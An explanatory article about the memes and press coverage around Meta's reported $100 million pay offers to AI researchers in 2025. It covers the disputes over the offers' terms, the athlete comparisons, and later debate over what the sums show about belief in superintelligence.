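# Memes about Zuckerberg's $100 million offers to AI researchers

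## June 2025: the $100 million claim and what Meta was offering

The $100 million offer memes are internet jokes about what Meta was willing to pay artificial intelligence researchers in the summer of 2025. They began after Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which would be paid for joining and be separate from salary and later stock grants. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, was then putting together a team to build "superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, and people online soon began treating researchers like traded athletes. Meta disputed Altman's account. Much of the disagreement was about whether $100 million was a signing bonus or a whole year's pay. The evidence best supports the view that Meta offered a few people $100 million as a year's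 pay.

### Why Meta was hiring

Meta had plenty of money and computing power, but its AI models were falling behind. Llama 4, released in April 2025, performed worse than expected, Fortune (2025) reported, and critics accused Meta of publishing test scores that made the models look more competitive than they were. Meta repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest version. It also had no "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had moved ahead in this area.

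Zuckerberg planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on data centres in 2025, which makes the pay offers look less strange. Ten packages of $100 million would total $1 billion, less than 2 percent of $64 billion.

Zuckerberg first tried to buy whole companies. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up run by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, turned him down, and so did Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that labels data that other companies use to train their models. The deal brought Scale's 28-year-old co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to run the new effort. Meta was gambling on him as a manager. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org* that Wang is not a computer scientist and that Meta was putting him in charge of many people who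 are.

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting of researchers personally. A Fortune (2025) newsletter of 12 June reported a rumour that he was meeting candidates at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto, hoping to build a team of 50. He worked from a set of names that the press called "The List". One researcher thought a message from him was a hoax and did not reply for several days. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said on a podcast that Zuckerberg had cooked soup and delivered it by hand to people he wanted to hire. Fortune (2025) reported Chen's account that December.

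### Altman's claim and the replies to it

Altman made his claim on *Uncapped*, his brother Jack's podcast, in an episode released on 17 June. He said Meta had started making "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp [compensation] per year". He called this crazy and said he was "really happy" that "at least so far, none of our best people" had accepted. According to TechRepublic's *Altman Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers*, he also criticised the strategy of offering "a ton of upfront, guaranteed comp", which suggests that he did mean money paid at the start.

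Taken literally, Altman's claim describes a $100 million signing bonus plus more than $100 million in pay every year, or more than half a billion dollars over four years. M.G. Siegler wrote in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, an essay on his technology site Spyglass, that Altman more likely meant a single year's total, including the bonus, or had confused the bonus with the whole pay package. Siegler also left open the possibility that Altman misspoke on purpose.

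On 10 June, a week before the podcast, The New York Times had already reported that Meta was offering dozens of researchers "seven- to nine-figure compensation packages", the largest of which would be worth at least $100 million. The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 June that "some people" were offered $100 million packages. Siegler compared these passages and noticed that both newspapers referred to packages, while Altman had referred to bonuses.

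The first denial came from Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers Meta hired. He, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai had opened OpenAI's Zurich office after leaving Google DeepMind. On 26 June Beyer announced on X that all three were joining Meta and added, "no, we did not get 100M sign-on, that’s fake news" (reprinted in ITC.ua, 2025).

Beyer's denial covered only three people and one form of payment, though many readers took it more broadly, and he gave no figure for what the three did get. Gerut (2025), in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*, wrote that they were not getting $100 million apiece, which is a broader claim than Beyer made. She also reported that a commenter on his post guessed Altman had mentioned the number so that anyone with an offer from Meta would feel underpaid. Beyer replied, "Yes, it was a brilliant move, gotta give him that".

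A researcher who would have accepted $20 million may refuse it or ask for more after hearing that the going rate is $100 million. The Decoder, a German AI news site, raised the same possibility but could not tell whether Altman had heard the figure from his own staff or was trying to disrupt Meta's recruiting. Siegler saw a second effect, inside Meta. The median Meta employee earned $417,400 in 2024, according to Gerut, so a $100 million hire would make about 240 times as much. Meta's highest-paid executive, chief operating officer Javier Olivan, received $25.5 million.

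Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered Altman at a staff meeting, also on 26 June. "Sam is just being dishonest here," he said, in remarks that The Verge obtained and Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* quoted. He said Altman was implying that Meta made such offers to everyone it approached. "Look, you guys, the market's hot. It's not that hot." Bosworth said that Meta was filling a small number of leadership roles and that those people did command a premium. He said of the terms, "It's not [a] sign-on bonus. It’s all these different things."

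He added that OpenAI was making counter-offers, "creating a small market" for these few people. He also said that Altman was exaggerating because Meta was succeeding in hiring away OpenAI's staff. The two claims are slightly at odds, since he used the counter-offers to explain why some OpenAI staff had stayed.

Bosworth never said that $100 million was wrong as a total. Siegler called his answer misdirection at best, because it disputed only the form of the offer, and $100 million is extraordinary in any form. Siegler also looked up Bosworth's own pay, which was just under $24 million a year, nearly all of it in stock, or close to $100 million over four years.

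### What a $100 million offer consisted of

Wired published the fullest account of the terms at the start of July. It reported that Meta was offering top researchers up to $300 million over four years, and that total compensation (salary, bonuses and stock) could pass $100 million in the first year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) repeated both figures. According to TelecomLive's summary of the story, *Meta offering OpenAI researchers up to $300 million*, Wired's unnamed sources counted at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff, with much of the stock arriving in the first year. Zuckerberg also promised candidates that they would not have to worry about access to the specialised chips that AI research depends on.

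Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called such statements false and said that people had "misrepresented" the company's pay packages "all over the place". He did not supply correct numbers. The article *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports his denial and adds that Meta had offered $300 million to none of the 16 or more scientists and engineers it had by then hired from other companies. Siegler, reading Wired's story, concluded that everyone who had received the very largest offers had so far refused them. So the top figure describes what Meta was prepared to pay, and the people who actually moved seem to have settled for less. (Reports of Meta's offers to two other researchers, Matt Deitke and Andrew Tulloch, came later that summer.)

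Most of the money was in stock. Companies like Meta usually grant restricted stock units (RSUs), which are shares that the company promises to an employee and hands over in stages. A share "vests", or becomes the employee's own, usually after a set time in the job. Researchers told The Information about offers with an eight-figure cash signing bonus (between $10 million and $99 million), on top of eight figures in stock per year.

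To see why the distinction matters, suppose Meta offers a researcher $300 million over four years, a hypothetical package that fits these reports. The first year's $100 million consists of a $15 million cash signing bonus, a $1 million salary, and $84 million in RSUs that vest in four equal quarterly parts. The other $200 million, nearly all stock, follows over the next three years. The table compares what the researcher has received from the first year's package with what a $100 million cash bonus and the same salary would have brought.

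| Money received | First-year total of $100 million, mostly stock | Signing bonus of $100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the first day | $15 million | $100 million |
| After six months | $57.5 million | $100.5 million |
| After one year | $100 million | $101 million |
| After one year, if Meta's shares lose a fifth of their value before any vest | $83.2 million | $101 million |

After a year the two packages have paid nearly the same amount, provided the share price holds, which is why Siegler could say that the difference hardly mattered to an outsider. It matters a great deal to the employer. A researcher on the stock package who leaves after six months gives up $42 million of the first year's shares and everything promised for later, whereas one with the cash bonus has already been paid. Paoli (2025) interviewed Edgar Perez, a corporate trainer, for *Mark Zuckerberg has a literal list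 of AI all-stars*. Perez asked what would happen if somebody quit within a week: "Will they return the bonuses?" A contract can require that, but a company that wants people to stay does better to pay them slowly. Siegler thought this alone made nine-figure signing bonuses improbable.

The real terms may have been stricter than in the example. Bloomberg reported that Meta typically tied its stock grants to performance, that they might take longer than the usual four years to vest, and that Meta could vary the payout with its share price. This is hard to reconcile with Wired's account of stock handed over early, though different people may have received different contracts. Meta's stock was clearly more valuable than OpenAI's in one respect, because anyone can sell Meta shares on the open market, while OpenAI's employees had to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

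The four named people who made statements about the offers all had an interest in the matter. Altman was describing approaches to staff he wanted to keep. Beyer had first-hand knowledge only of his own contract. Bosworth was speaking to colleagues who earned far less than the newcomers, in a meeting he may have expected to stay private, and Stone was speaking for the company. None of the four gave the terms of any specific offer. The detailed figures, including Wired's $300 million, come from unnamed sources. A total of about $100 million is believable because several newsrooms arrived at it separately, and because Bosworth denied a different claim although he had every reason to deny this one.

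The claim spread more widely than the correction. Within days of the two denials, The New York Times stated as fact that Meta was offering signing bonuses "that top $100 million", and later in the same article described "compensation packages worth as much as $100 million". On 20 July, a photo caption in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) still said chief executives were offering hiring bonuses, but it omitted the word "million" and gave the amount as $100. Goldman was more careful, and wrote of "rumored $100 million compensation offers".

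### The memos of late June

By the last weekend of June the departures were hurting OpenAI. In a memo to staff, which Wired published on Saturday 28 June, Chen wrote that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said he and Altman were talking "around the clock" to people with offers. He added that they were "recalibrating comp" and looking for other ways to reward the best researchers, but that he would not keep anyone "at the price of fairness to others".

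On Monday 30 June Zuckerberg sent Meta's staff a memo of his own, which Fortune printed in full. It gathered the company's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former head of the programming site GitHub, would lead it with him. Zuckerberg then named 11 recruits:

- Seven came from OpenAI: Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shengjia Zhao, whom the memo credits as a co-creator of ChatGPT.
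- Jack Rae and Pei Sun came from Google DeepMind, where both had worked on its Gemini models.
- Joel Pobar came from Anthropic, having spent 11 years at Meta before that.
- Johan Schalkwyk, once a senior engineer at Google, came from the voice-AI start-up Sesame.

The memo's entries point to seven former OpenAI staff, though Paoli counted only five. Beyer and his two Zurich colleagues are not on the list, so OpenAI had lost at least ten people. Zuckerberg wrote that he wanted to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", but did not mention pay.

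Altman answered the same day in a Slack message to his employees, which Wired obtained. He wrote that Meta was acting in a way that felt "somewhat distasteful", according to Quartz. He said he had lost track of how many OpenAI people Meta had tried to make its chief scientist. He also wrote that there would always be some mercenaries in the industry, but that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’*. The Information reported that OpenAI's own stock-based pay had grown more than fivefold in the previous year, to $4.4 billion, more than the company's entire revenue.

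## June and July 2025: the jokes and how they worked

People were joking about the $100 million figure before it was clear what it meant. By the end of June it had "rightfully become a meme", according to *Meta says it’s winning the talent war with OpenAI*, a Verge newsletter reposted by Digitpatrox. John Coogan, who hosts the daily online talk show TBPN with Jordi Hays, said the joke spread because the number was round. If it had been $80 million, he told viewers on 30 June, "it wouldn't be going nearly as viral".

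Coogan also doubted the number. He had heard the analyst Dylan Patel suggest that a total earned over several years had turned into a signing bonus through a "game of telephone". Coogan mentioned this in the episode where he and Hays read out jokes about the figure, so at least some people spread the jokes without needing to believe it.

### Researchers as athletes

The Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a show that OpenAI has since bought (Bond, 2026), covers the tech industry in the style of sports television. On 30 June, the day Zuckerberg named his 11 recruits, TBPN posted a picture of one of them, Jiahui Yu, over the word "TRADED". Yu had helped lead research on several of OpenAI's models, and the card presented his move the way sports media present a player changing clubs.

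The Ringer's *The Summer of Free AI-gency* recounts that somebody replied with a stock photo of a burning LeBron James jersey, edited to show Yu's name and OpenAI's logo. Basketball fans in Cleveland burned James's jerseys in 2010, when he left their team for Miami. The edit is funny because it treats Yu like a sports star, though few people outside the industry had heard of him.

A few days later TBPN announced that Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, had "entered the trade portal" and that rumour had him "taking his talents to Meta". The breathless tone would have been recognisable even to readers who missed the two sports references. The first was to the "transfer portal", which American college athletes enter when they want to change teams. The second was to LeBron James, who announced in 2010 that he would take his talents to South Beach.

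The hosts were not sports fans, according to Briefly's *The AI talent wars look like pro sports drafts*, a summary of a Business Insider story. They played up the absurdity of treating researchers as athletes. Hays told viewers on 30 June that Coogan, on his way to his first mixed martial arts event, had asked who was "playing". Jim Cramer's stock-market show *Mad Money* and The Ringer's coverage of Hollywood had already borrowed from sports television, according to UnHerd.

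Other people supplied their own versions, several of which The Ringer collected:

- One onlooker called Meta "basically the yankees or the dodgers", two rich baseball teams that buy stars, and warned that "the world expects rings", which players receive for winning a championship.
- Smit Patel, an entrepreneur, asked whether Zuckerberg was the "GOAT of corp dev", meaning the greatest of all time at buying companies.
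- Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, wrote that investors overpay for "aging LeBrons" and would do better with first-round draft picks. He likened his own programme's demo day to the draft lottery.

Tan was advertising as well as joking. For a fee, people were now helping researchers negotiate their pay, "like agents for athletes", as the investor Sarah Guo wrote. The comparison to athletes was older than Altman's podcast appearance. In December 2024 Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, said that hiring a top researcher was "like looking for LeBron James".

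### Checking the sums

In early July, the influencer Anthony Pompliano wrote in a post that The Ringer quoted, "AI engineers are getting paid more than LeBron James, Shohei Ohtani, or Juan Soto," and called it "Revenge of the nerds." The table compares the largest package that Wired reported, $300 million over four years, with what the three athletes' teams had agreed to pay them.

| Contract | Total | Years | Average per year |
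| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest reported Meta offer | $300 million | 4 | $75 million |
| Shohei Ohtani, Los Angeles Dodgers | $700 million | 10 | $70 million |
| LeBron James, Los Angeles Lakers, 2025–26 season | $52.6 million | 1 | $52.6 million |
| Juan Soto, New York Mets | $765 million | 15 | $51 million |

Pompliano was right about the top of the range, though only barely in Ohtani's case. But everyone who had received the largest offers had apparently turned them down, so nobody was yet "getting paid" $300 million. The largest package the press had reported for a named recruit was $200 million over several years, for Ruoming Pang, the former head of Apple's AI models team. Over four years that would be $50 million a year, slightly less than James's salary. The table also leaves out endorsements. Forbes estimated in May 2025 that each of the three athletes had made more than $100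 million in the past year, including endorsements.

The contracts resemble Meta's in that the headline figure gives little indication of when the money is paid. Ohtani agreed to take only $2 million a year during his contract and collect the rest later. Soto got a signing bonus of $75 million, less than the one Altman described, although such bonuses are normal in professional baseball and his contract is one of the largest ever signed.

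The comparison with company bosses is more lopsided. The median chief executive of a large American company made $17.1 million in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Apple's Tim Cook made $63 million, less than a researcher would have made at $75 million a year.

A second sporting comparison also got the money wrong. A post that Hays read out on 30 June compared Yu to the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, claiming that Real Madrid had spent 80 million to sign Ronaldo from Manchester United and Meta had paid 100 million to sign Yu from OpenAI. An account named Toucan replied that nerds had complained for decades about overpaid athletes and now had a nine-figure market of their own, and added, "Take that LeBron Jameson." The mangled name is part of the joke, because it shows that the person gloating over athletes doesn't follow sport.

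The £80 million Real Madrid paid Manchester United for Ronaldo in 2009 was a transfer fee, which released him from his contract. Real Madrid paid his wages on top. The fee was worth about $130 million at the time, so Ronaldo cost more than Yu even if Meta paid $100 million for Yu, which nobody has shown. Any money Meta spent on hiring Yu went to Yu, not to OpenAI. The closest thing to a transfer fee that summer was what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI, the deal that brought it Alexandr Wang.

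"TRADED" was wrong for the same reason. Hays had earlier joked on X about AI companies swapping staff like basketball teams. During the 30 June show, a viewer recalled the idea and imagined OpenAI sending researchers to Anthropic along with a couple of new graduates from the University of Waterloo. Hays replied that the real movement was "very one way". Coogan added that everyone in tech was a free agent "at all times", because no contract could hold them for five years. He imagined a football player changing sides at half-time because the other team had offered more.

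The most serious objection came from an OpenAI employee who posts under the pseudonym roon, and the hosts read it out. Roon argued that "the athlete metaphor is somewhat wrong" because a researcher who changes employers takes not only their own ability, as an athlete does, but also the old employer's knowledge of which methods work and which fail. That knowledge may have cost billions of dollars to acquire. If rivals can get it by hiring one person, and patents do not protect it, companies will spend too little on research. Roon therefore saw a case for non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. Coogan pointed out that these would sharply lower the pay of researchers like roon.

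Coogan also guessed that a senior OpenAI researcher at Meta during the work on Llama 4 would have told the company to worry less about the scale of its initial training and release a reasoning model. Such knowledge explains the offers better than star quality does. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, Avi Goldfarb, a professor at the University of Toronto's business school, raised a different problem with the analogy. Only one team wins a championship each year, but "in business, there can be lots of winners".

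### Inflation and envy

Some jokes treated $100 million as a small sum. Katie Notopoulos, a technology journalist, mocked the "loser" who had accepted only that much. The Daily Upside's *Zuckerberg Shells Out Lavishly for Superintelligence Super Team* opened with "A million-dollar pay package isn't cool", then gave Pang's $200 million as an example of one that was. The line plays on a scene in *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about Facebook's founding, in which a character tells Zuckerberg that a million dollars isn't cool but a billion is.

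The running joke on TBPN was to price things in AI researchers. Coogan, reading out a newspaper story about Apple's Formula 1 film, noted that its budget of nearly $250 million was "more than two AI researchers". When Meta's shares rose by about half a percent, the hosts put the gain at $5 billion, and Coogan worked out that this would pay for 50 researchers. "That's exactly how many you need," he said. Zuckerberg was rumoured to want a team of 50.

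Pay for AI researchers had risen, whatever the correct figure for the offers. The Ringer cited a 2018 New York Times article that called salaries of $300,000 to $1.9 million for AI specialists "eye-popping". Most of Meta's researchers were still paid within that older range or below it. Fortune reported that senior research scientists there earned about $581,000 a year, and at that rate it would take 172 years to make $100 million.

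The envy jokes were about this gap. Packy McCormick, who writes the business newsletter *Not Boring*, joked about never getting an offer, and Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, asked for a fake résumé. Neither is an AI researcher, and their jokes work for anyone who has compared their own salary with one in the news.

The subject was more delicate inside Meta. Many new engineers attended the staff meeting where Bosworth disputed Altman's claim. He told them they "didn't screw up" by joining on ordinary terms, and added, "Comp is right where it should be." According to the Digitpatrox repost, they laughed and clapped. The joke suited the occasion because it acknowledged the resentment without conceding that anyone deserved a pay rise.

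Vineet Agrawal, an investor in health start-ups, aimed his version at the recruits. He wrote on LinkedIn that anyone who chooses an employer purely for $100 million will "leave you for $101 million", a line Fortune quoted in its report on the new lab. The joke works only if money was the sole attraction, but Meta was also offering researchers a great deal of computing power.

### Jokes about the two companies

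An OpenAI executive made one of the best jokes, but it aged badly within a week. On Tuesday 24 June, Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, appeared before nearly 700 people in San Francisco at a live recording of Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast. A host asked whether Zuckerberg really believed in superintelligence or was only using the word to recruit. "I think he believes he's super intelligent," Lightcap said. One of the hosts shouted, "Lightcap, off the ropes!", as if commentating on a wrestling match.

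People can get the quip without knowing anything about AI, as long as they know Zuckerberg's reputation for self-confidence. It also let the two executives avoid the question. When they were asked next whether Meta's hiring raid had shaken their confidence, they replied, "We're feeling good." Over the next few days, news broke that Meta had hired at least four people from OpenAI. Casey Newton, one of the podcast's hosts, wrote in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* that Meta's efforts "may not have been as easy to dismiss" if the hosts had known about the hires.

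Altman's remark that "none of our best people" had accepted also became a joke when people reposted it as the departures mounted. The AI writer Shawn Wang, who posts as swyx, summed up the change as going from the good people not leaving to "someone has broken into our home", a line from Chen's memo. The joke needed no exaggeration because both statements came from OpenAI's leaders. On TBPN, Hays read out the new recruits' achievements from Zuckerberg's memo and observed that they did not match what Altman had said.

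The investor Bill Gurley made fun of OpenAI's finances by pointing out that a company already planning to lose $7 billion that year was now reconsidering its pay "to be more aggressive", and added a cowboy-hat emoji. A poster named Satwik Singh mocked Meta's products while admiring its wealth. Singh thought Altman had misjudged Zuckerberg, who had burned through $20 billion on virtual-reality headsets "with Nintendo Wii graphics and didn't even flinch".

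When Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", people replied by bringing up OpenAI's attempt to move away from its nonprofit form. They had a point, because a company changing its structure to attract investors was poorly placed to lecture employees about money. The TBPN hosts had already found another weakness in the slogan on 30 June, two days before they covered Altman's message. Hays played a loyal employee who never took Meta's call, learned what a colleague got for threatening to leave, and wanted the same, saying "I'm a missionary." OpenAI could match Meta's offers or reward loyal employees equally, but doing both would be very expensive.

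The jokes about Anthropic were gentler. Wired had reported that Meta considered Anthropic's staff a poor cultural fit, and Coogan said that true believers would not care about $100 million "in a post scarcity world". Hays answered, "Senator, we sell ads", nearly quoting Zuckerberg's 2018 reply to a senator who asked how Facebook made money without charging its users.

Many other jokes drew on Zuckerberg's past. On 26 June the hosts acted out a scene from a supposed sequel to *The Social Network*, in which he and Nat Friedman discuss Llama in dense technical jargon. They said they had found the script at a gym and that it might be a prank, according to TBPN Digest's *Social Network 2 is officially in development* (2025). Four days later Hays imagined Zuckerberg building a "hot or not" site that would show researchers two colleagues at a time and make them choose. Zuckerberg had built a similar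 site at Harvard to compare his fellow students' looks.

In mid-July The Information, a technology publication, launched a streaming news programme with an interview with Zuckerberg about his hiring, but a fault left him without sound. 404 Media's *Saving the Lost Silent Zuckerberg Interview With the Amazing Power of AI* treated the footage as an ancient artifact and asked whether Meta's "all-powerful AI" could recover his words.

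### Soham Parekh

At the start of July, the same online community turned to a second hiring story. Soham Parekh, a software engineer, had been working for several start-ups at once without telling them. He admitted in an interview on TBPN that he had held three or four jobs at a time. The Ringer reports that he had blamed drone strikes for unfinished work, and that one of his cover letters included the sentence "I am not athletic."

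The Meta and Soham Parekh stories overlapped almost exactly. The TBPN episode of 2 July has one segment on Altman's attack on Meta and another titled "Who Is Soham Parekh?" Four days later, the newsletter Big Machines put "Free Soham Parekh" and Meta's raid on OpenAI in the same headline. It also declared the "AI Transfer Window" open, a reference to the weeks in which football clubs may buy players. Mark Cuban, the investor and longtime owner of the Dallas Mavericks basketball team, wrote that he was excited the team had signed Parekh, who had been "kind of under the radar". People mocked Cuban for making the joke days late.

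Parekh fitted easily into the sports jokes because he was the opposite case. Meta was offering a few people a fortune to do one job, while he had collected ordinary salaries from several, whether or not he did the work. Both stories also raised the question of how well tech companies can judge the people they hire, and Parekh's was embarrassing for the start-ups that had employed him.

### How the press carried the jokes

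On their 30 June show, the TBPN hosts gave only one measure of the jokes' popularity, and it was modest. They noticed that a "traded" post, apparently by their intern Tyler Cosgrove, had reached about 4,000 likes. News sites then brought the jokes to readers who did not follow AI researchers on X. Mashable covered them on 2 July in an article reposted as Creative Collaboration's *Meta and OpenAI’s ugly AI brain race tickles the internet* (2025). It placed the excitement in "the AI corner of the internet" and mentioned that one of Meta's recruits disputed the bonuses. But it also stated that Ronaldo "was paid" £80 million, which presented the transfer fee as wages and made the comparison with a signing bonus look sounder than it was.

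The claim about bonuses also grew as it was repeated. Altman himself had spoken only of offers, but on 10 July, two weeks after the denials, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had hired more than a dozen researchers in a week and given each "immediate cash bonuses worth up to $100 million".

The Ronaldo post was still circulating in August 2026, when the Chinese technology site 智东西 retold it in *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事*. The article gave the £80 million fee as 80 million US dollars. It also said Yu had very probably been one of the people offered $100 million, but gave no evidence.

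## July and August 2025: larger offers and what people took them to show

By the time newspapers were explaining the jokes, the offers had passed $100 million. Press reports put one package at $200 million in July and another at up to $1.5 billion by the start of August. People began to treat these sums as evidence about the race to superintelligence, and some of the most sceptical were writers who worry about the dangers of AI.

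### Pang, Deitke and Tulloch

Bloomberg reported on 9 July that Meta had offered Ruoming Pang, Apple's head of AI models, more than $200 million over several years. Most of it was stock, according to *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million* (Shibu, 2025). According to TipRanks's summary of the story, much of the money depended on performance targets and years of service, as with Meta's other stock grants. Apple did not try to match the offer, which exceeded what it paid anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. TweakTown's *Meta paid an insane $200 million signing bonus* repeated June's mistake of calling the whole package a signing bonus, although the article itself listed a salary and shares as parts of it.

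Matt Deitke was 24 and had dropped out of the University of Washington. He had worked on a chatbot called Molmo at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, then helped found Vercept, a start-up that trains AI to operate computers. That summer Zuckerberg phoned him, and Meta offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years. Deitke declined because he preferred to stay with Vercept, according to two sources cited in IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*. Zuckerberg then met him, and Meta doubled the offer to as much as $250 million. The New York Times broke the story, which The Star also ran as *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025).

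Deitke accepted. Benzinga's *'Zuck Reached Out And We Chatted'* quotes him calling Meta's project "the most exciting bet I've seen in tech history". Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* reports that he could receive up to $100 million of the total in the first year. His deal is therefore the closest match, for a named person, to the figure in Altman's claim, though the $100 million was a first-year total and not a signing bonus.

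The largest offer followed a failed takeover. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg had tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. When she refused, he approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. His main target was Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder who had once worked at Facebook. The package could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, but only "with top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance", according to a passage Siegler quotes in *Meta's 'Anti-Godfather' Offers*. Tulloch turned it down at first. Siegler had earlier compared Meta's bids to the offer nobody can refuse in *The Godfather*, but he withdrew the comparison because people kept refusing the bids.

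Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the account "inaccurate and ridiculous". According to Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?*, he also said any package's value depended on Meta's share price and denied that Meta had tried to buy the start-up. Wired had reported offers of $200 million to $500 million to a quarter of Murati's team. Meta replied that it had approached only a handful of people and made one sizable offer. The $1.5 billion is best read as a maximum, since even the Journal's sources attached conditions to it. But Stone gave no lower number, and a package that pays out less than that can still be worth hundreds of millions.

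Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* warned that a fall in Meta's share price could leave recruits with nothing. That is true of stock options, which let an employee buy shares at a set price, but Bloomberg described grants of shares, which lose value only in proportion to the price.

Ars Technica compared Deitke's package with pay on the Manhattan Project and during the space race, and found no precedent for it in the history of science and engineering. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the atomic bomb's design, earned $10,000 in 1943, or about $191,000 after inflation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Salaries Surpass Those of NBA Stars and A-Bomb Maker*. Deitke's average of $62.5 million a year is about 327 times as much. But Oppenheimer worked for the government in wartime, and no rival employer was bidding for him. The American government paid him an ordinary professional salary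 even though it thought the bomb vital, so pay is a poor guide to a project's importance.

### Pay beside the cost of computing

One explanation for the offers is that even very expensive researchers cost little compared with the chips they use. Zuckerberg argued this in his July interview with The Information, saying that paying for the best people "is actually still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres.

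Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, made the same argument in more detail in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* (2025). He wrote that a typical software start-up spends 70 to 80 percent of its money on salaries, while a company that trains large AI models spends most of its money on hardware and so can afford to pay a small staff extremely well. He compared this to Netflix, which expected to spend $18 billion on content in 2025 and routinely paid its 14,000 employees above the market rate. Ng suggested that a company spending tens of billions on chips might as well spend a tenth of that on salaries.

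The table sets several of the offers against $72 billion, the top of Meta's planned range for capital spending in 2025.

| Offer | Average per year | Share of $72 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deitke, first offer | $31.25 million | 0.04% |
| Deitke, second offer | $62.5 million | 0.09% |
| Wired's early-July figure, $300 million over four years | $75 million | 0.10% |
| Tulloch, at the reported maximum | $250 million | 0.35% |
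| A team of 50 at $75 million each | $3.75 billion | 5.2% |

Meta could clearly afford to pay a researcher $75 million, but it is harder to tell whether that researcher would add that much more than a cheaper one. The Financial Times put typical packages for top AI engineers at $3 million to $7 million, according to Slashdot's *AI Arms Race Drives Engineer Pay To More Than $10 Million*, so Meta was offering some people at least ten times the going rate. Ng argued that the right people make sure the hardware "is used well". If all $72 billion went on AI equipment, a researcher who made it slightly more than 0.1 percent more useful would cover their own pay. Only part of the money was for AI, so the improvement would have to be somewhat larger.

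Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gave a fuller answer in May 2026 in *The economics of superstar AI researchers*. It applied what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability produce large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and several less able people cannot do the same job together. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten large experiments. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and the best researcher from three. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they tend to learn from the same two experiments. If nearly a billion people use the resulting model, the third finding may be worth a fortune.

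This explains how paying someone $75 million could make sense, but it doesn't show whether Meta chose the right people. Epoch AI said it knew of no good way to measure a researcher's quality, and that the companies might misjudge how much it matters. Such pay can also do harm outside Meta. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), a *Nature* article that cites a $250 million offer like Deitke's, argued that scientific institutions should build collaborative, mission-driven teams instead of chasing stars with enormous pay.

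### Belief in superintelligence, or catching up

Many people thought the offers showed that AI's leaders privately believed superintelligence was close and that the first company to build it would win everything. Axios attributed that belief to the industry's leaders in general. People reasoned that nobody would otherwise pay $1 billion for one researcher. Zuckerberg encouraged this interpretation when he defended the hiring to investors by saying that "superintelligence is going to improve every aspect of what we do".

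Several writers on AI safety disagreed, citing Zuckerberg's own account of superintelligence. At the end of July he published an essay promising everyone a "personal superintelligence", probably delivered through smart glasses, that would help them reach their goals, be better friends and grow as people. *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, contrasted this with other executives' talk of curing cancer and colonising Mars. It also noted that in 2014 he had told Elon Musk that talk of superintelligence's dangers made little sense because the technology was so far off. Max Kesin, who worked on machine learning at Meta, told the newsletter that Zuckerberg was more thoughtful about the subject inside the company.

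Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a long weekly newsletter and is usually known as Zvi, wrote in *AI #127* that he thought Zuckerberg meant clever glasses, chatbots and better feeds by "superintelligence". Zuckerberg reportedly told recruits that a self-improving AI would become very good at recommending Reels, Instagram's short videos. Zvi rejected the argument that Zuckerberg would not pay $1 billion for a researcher if that were all he saw at stake, replying, "That is indeed enough." Lightcap had dodged the question of whether Zuckerberg believed in superintelligence with a quip in June, but five weeks later people who took the subject very seriously were answering that he did not.

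Zvi's point holds even if Zuckerberg does think superintelligence is possible, because he could justify the sums while thinking it very unlikely. Epoch AI put the value of automating much of human labour at potentially tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the prize were $10 trillion and Zuckerberg saw only a 1 percent chance that it was real, a researcher who raised Meta's chance of winning it by a tenth of a percentage point would still be worth $100 million. Ng's case did not depend on superintelligence. He argued that AI-generated videos and posts could replace the ones people make, threatening Meta's advertising business.

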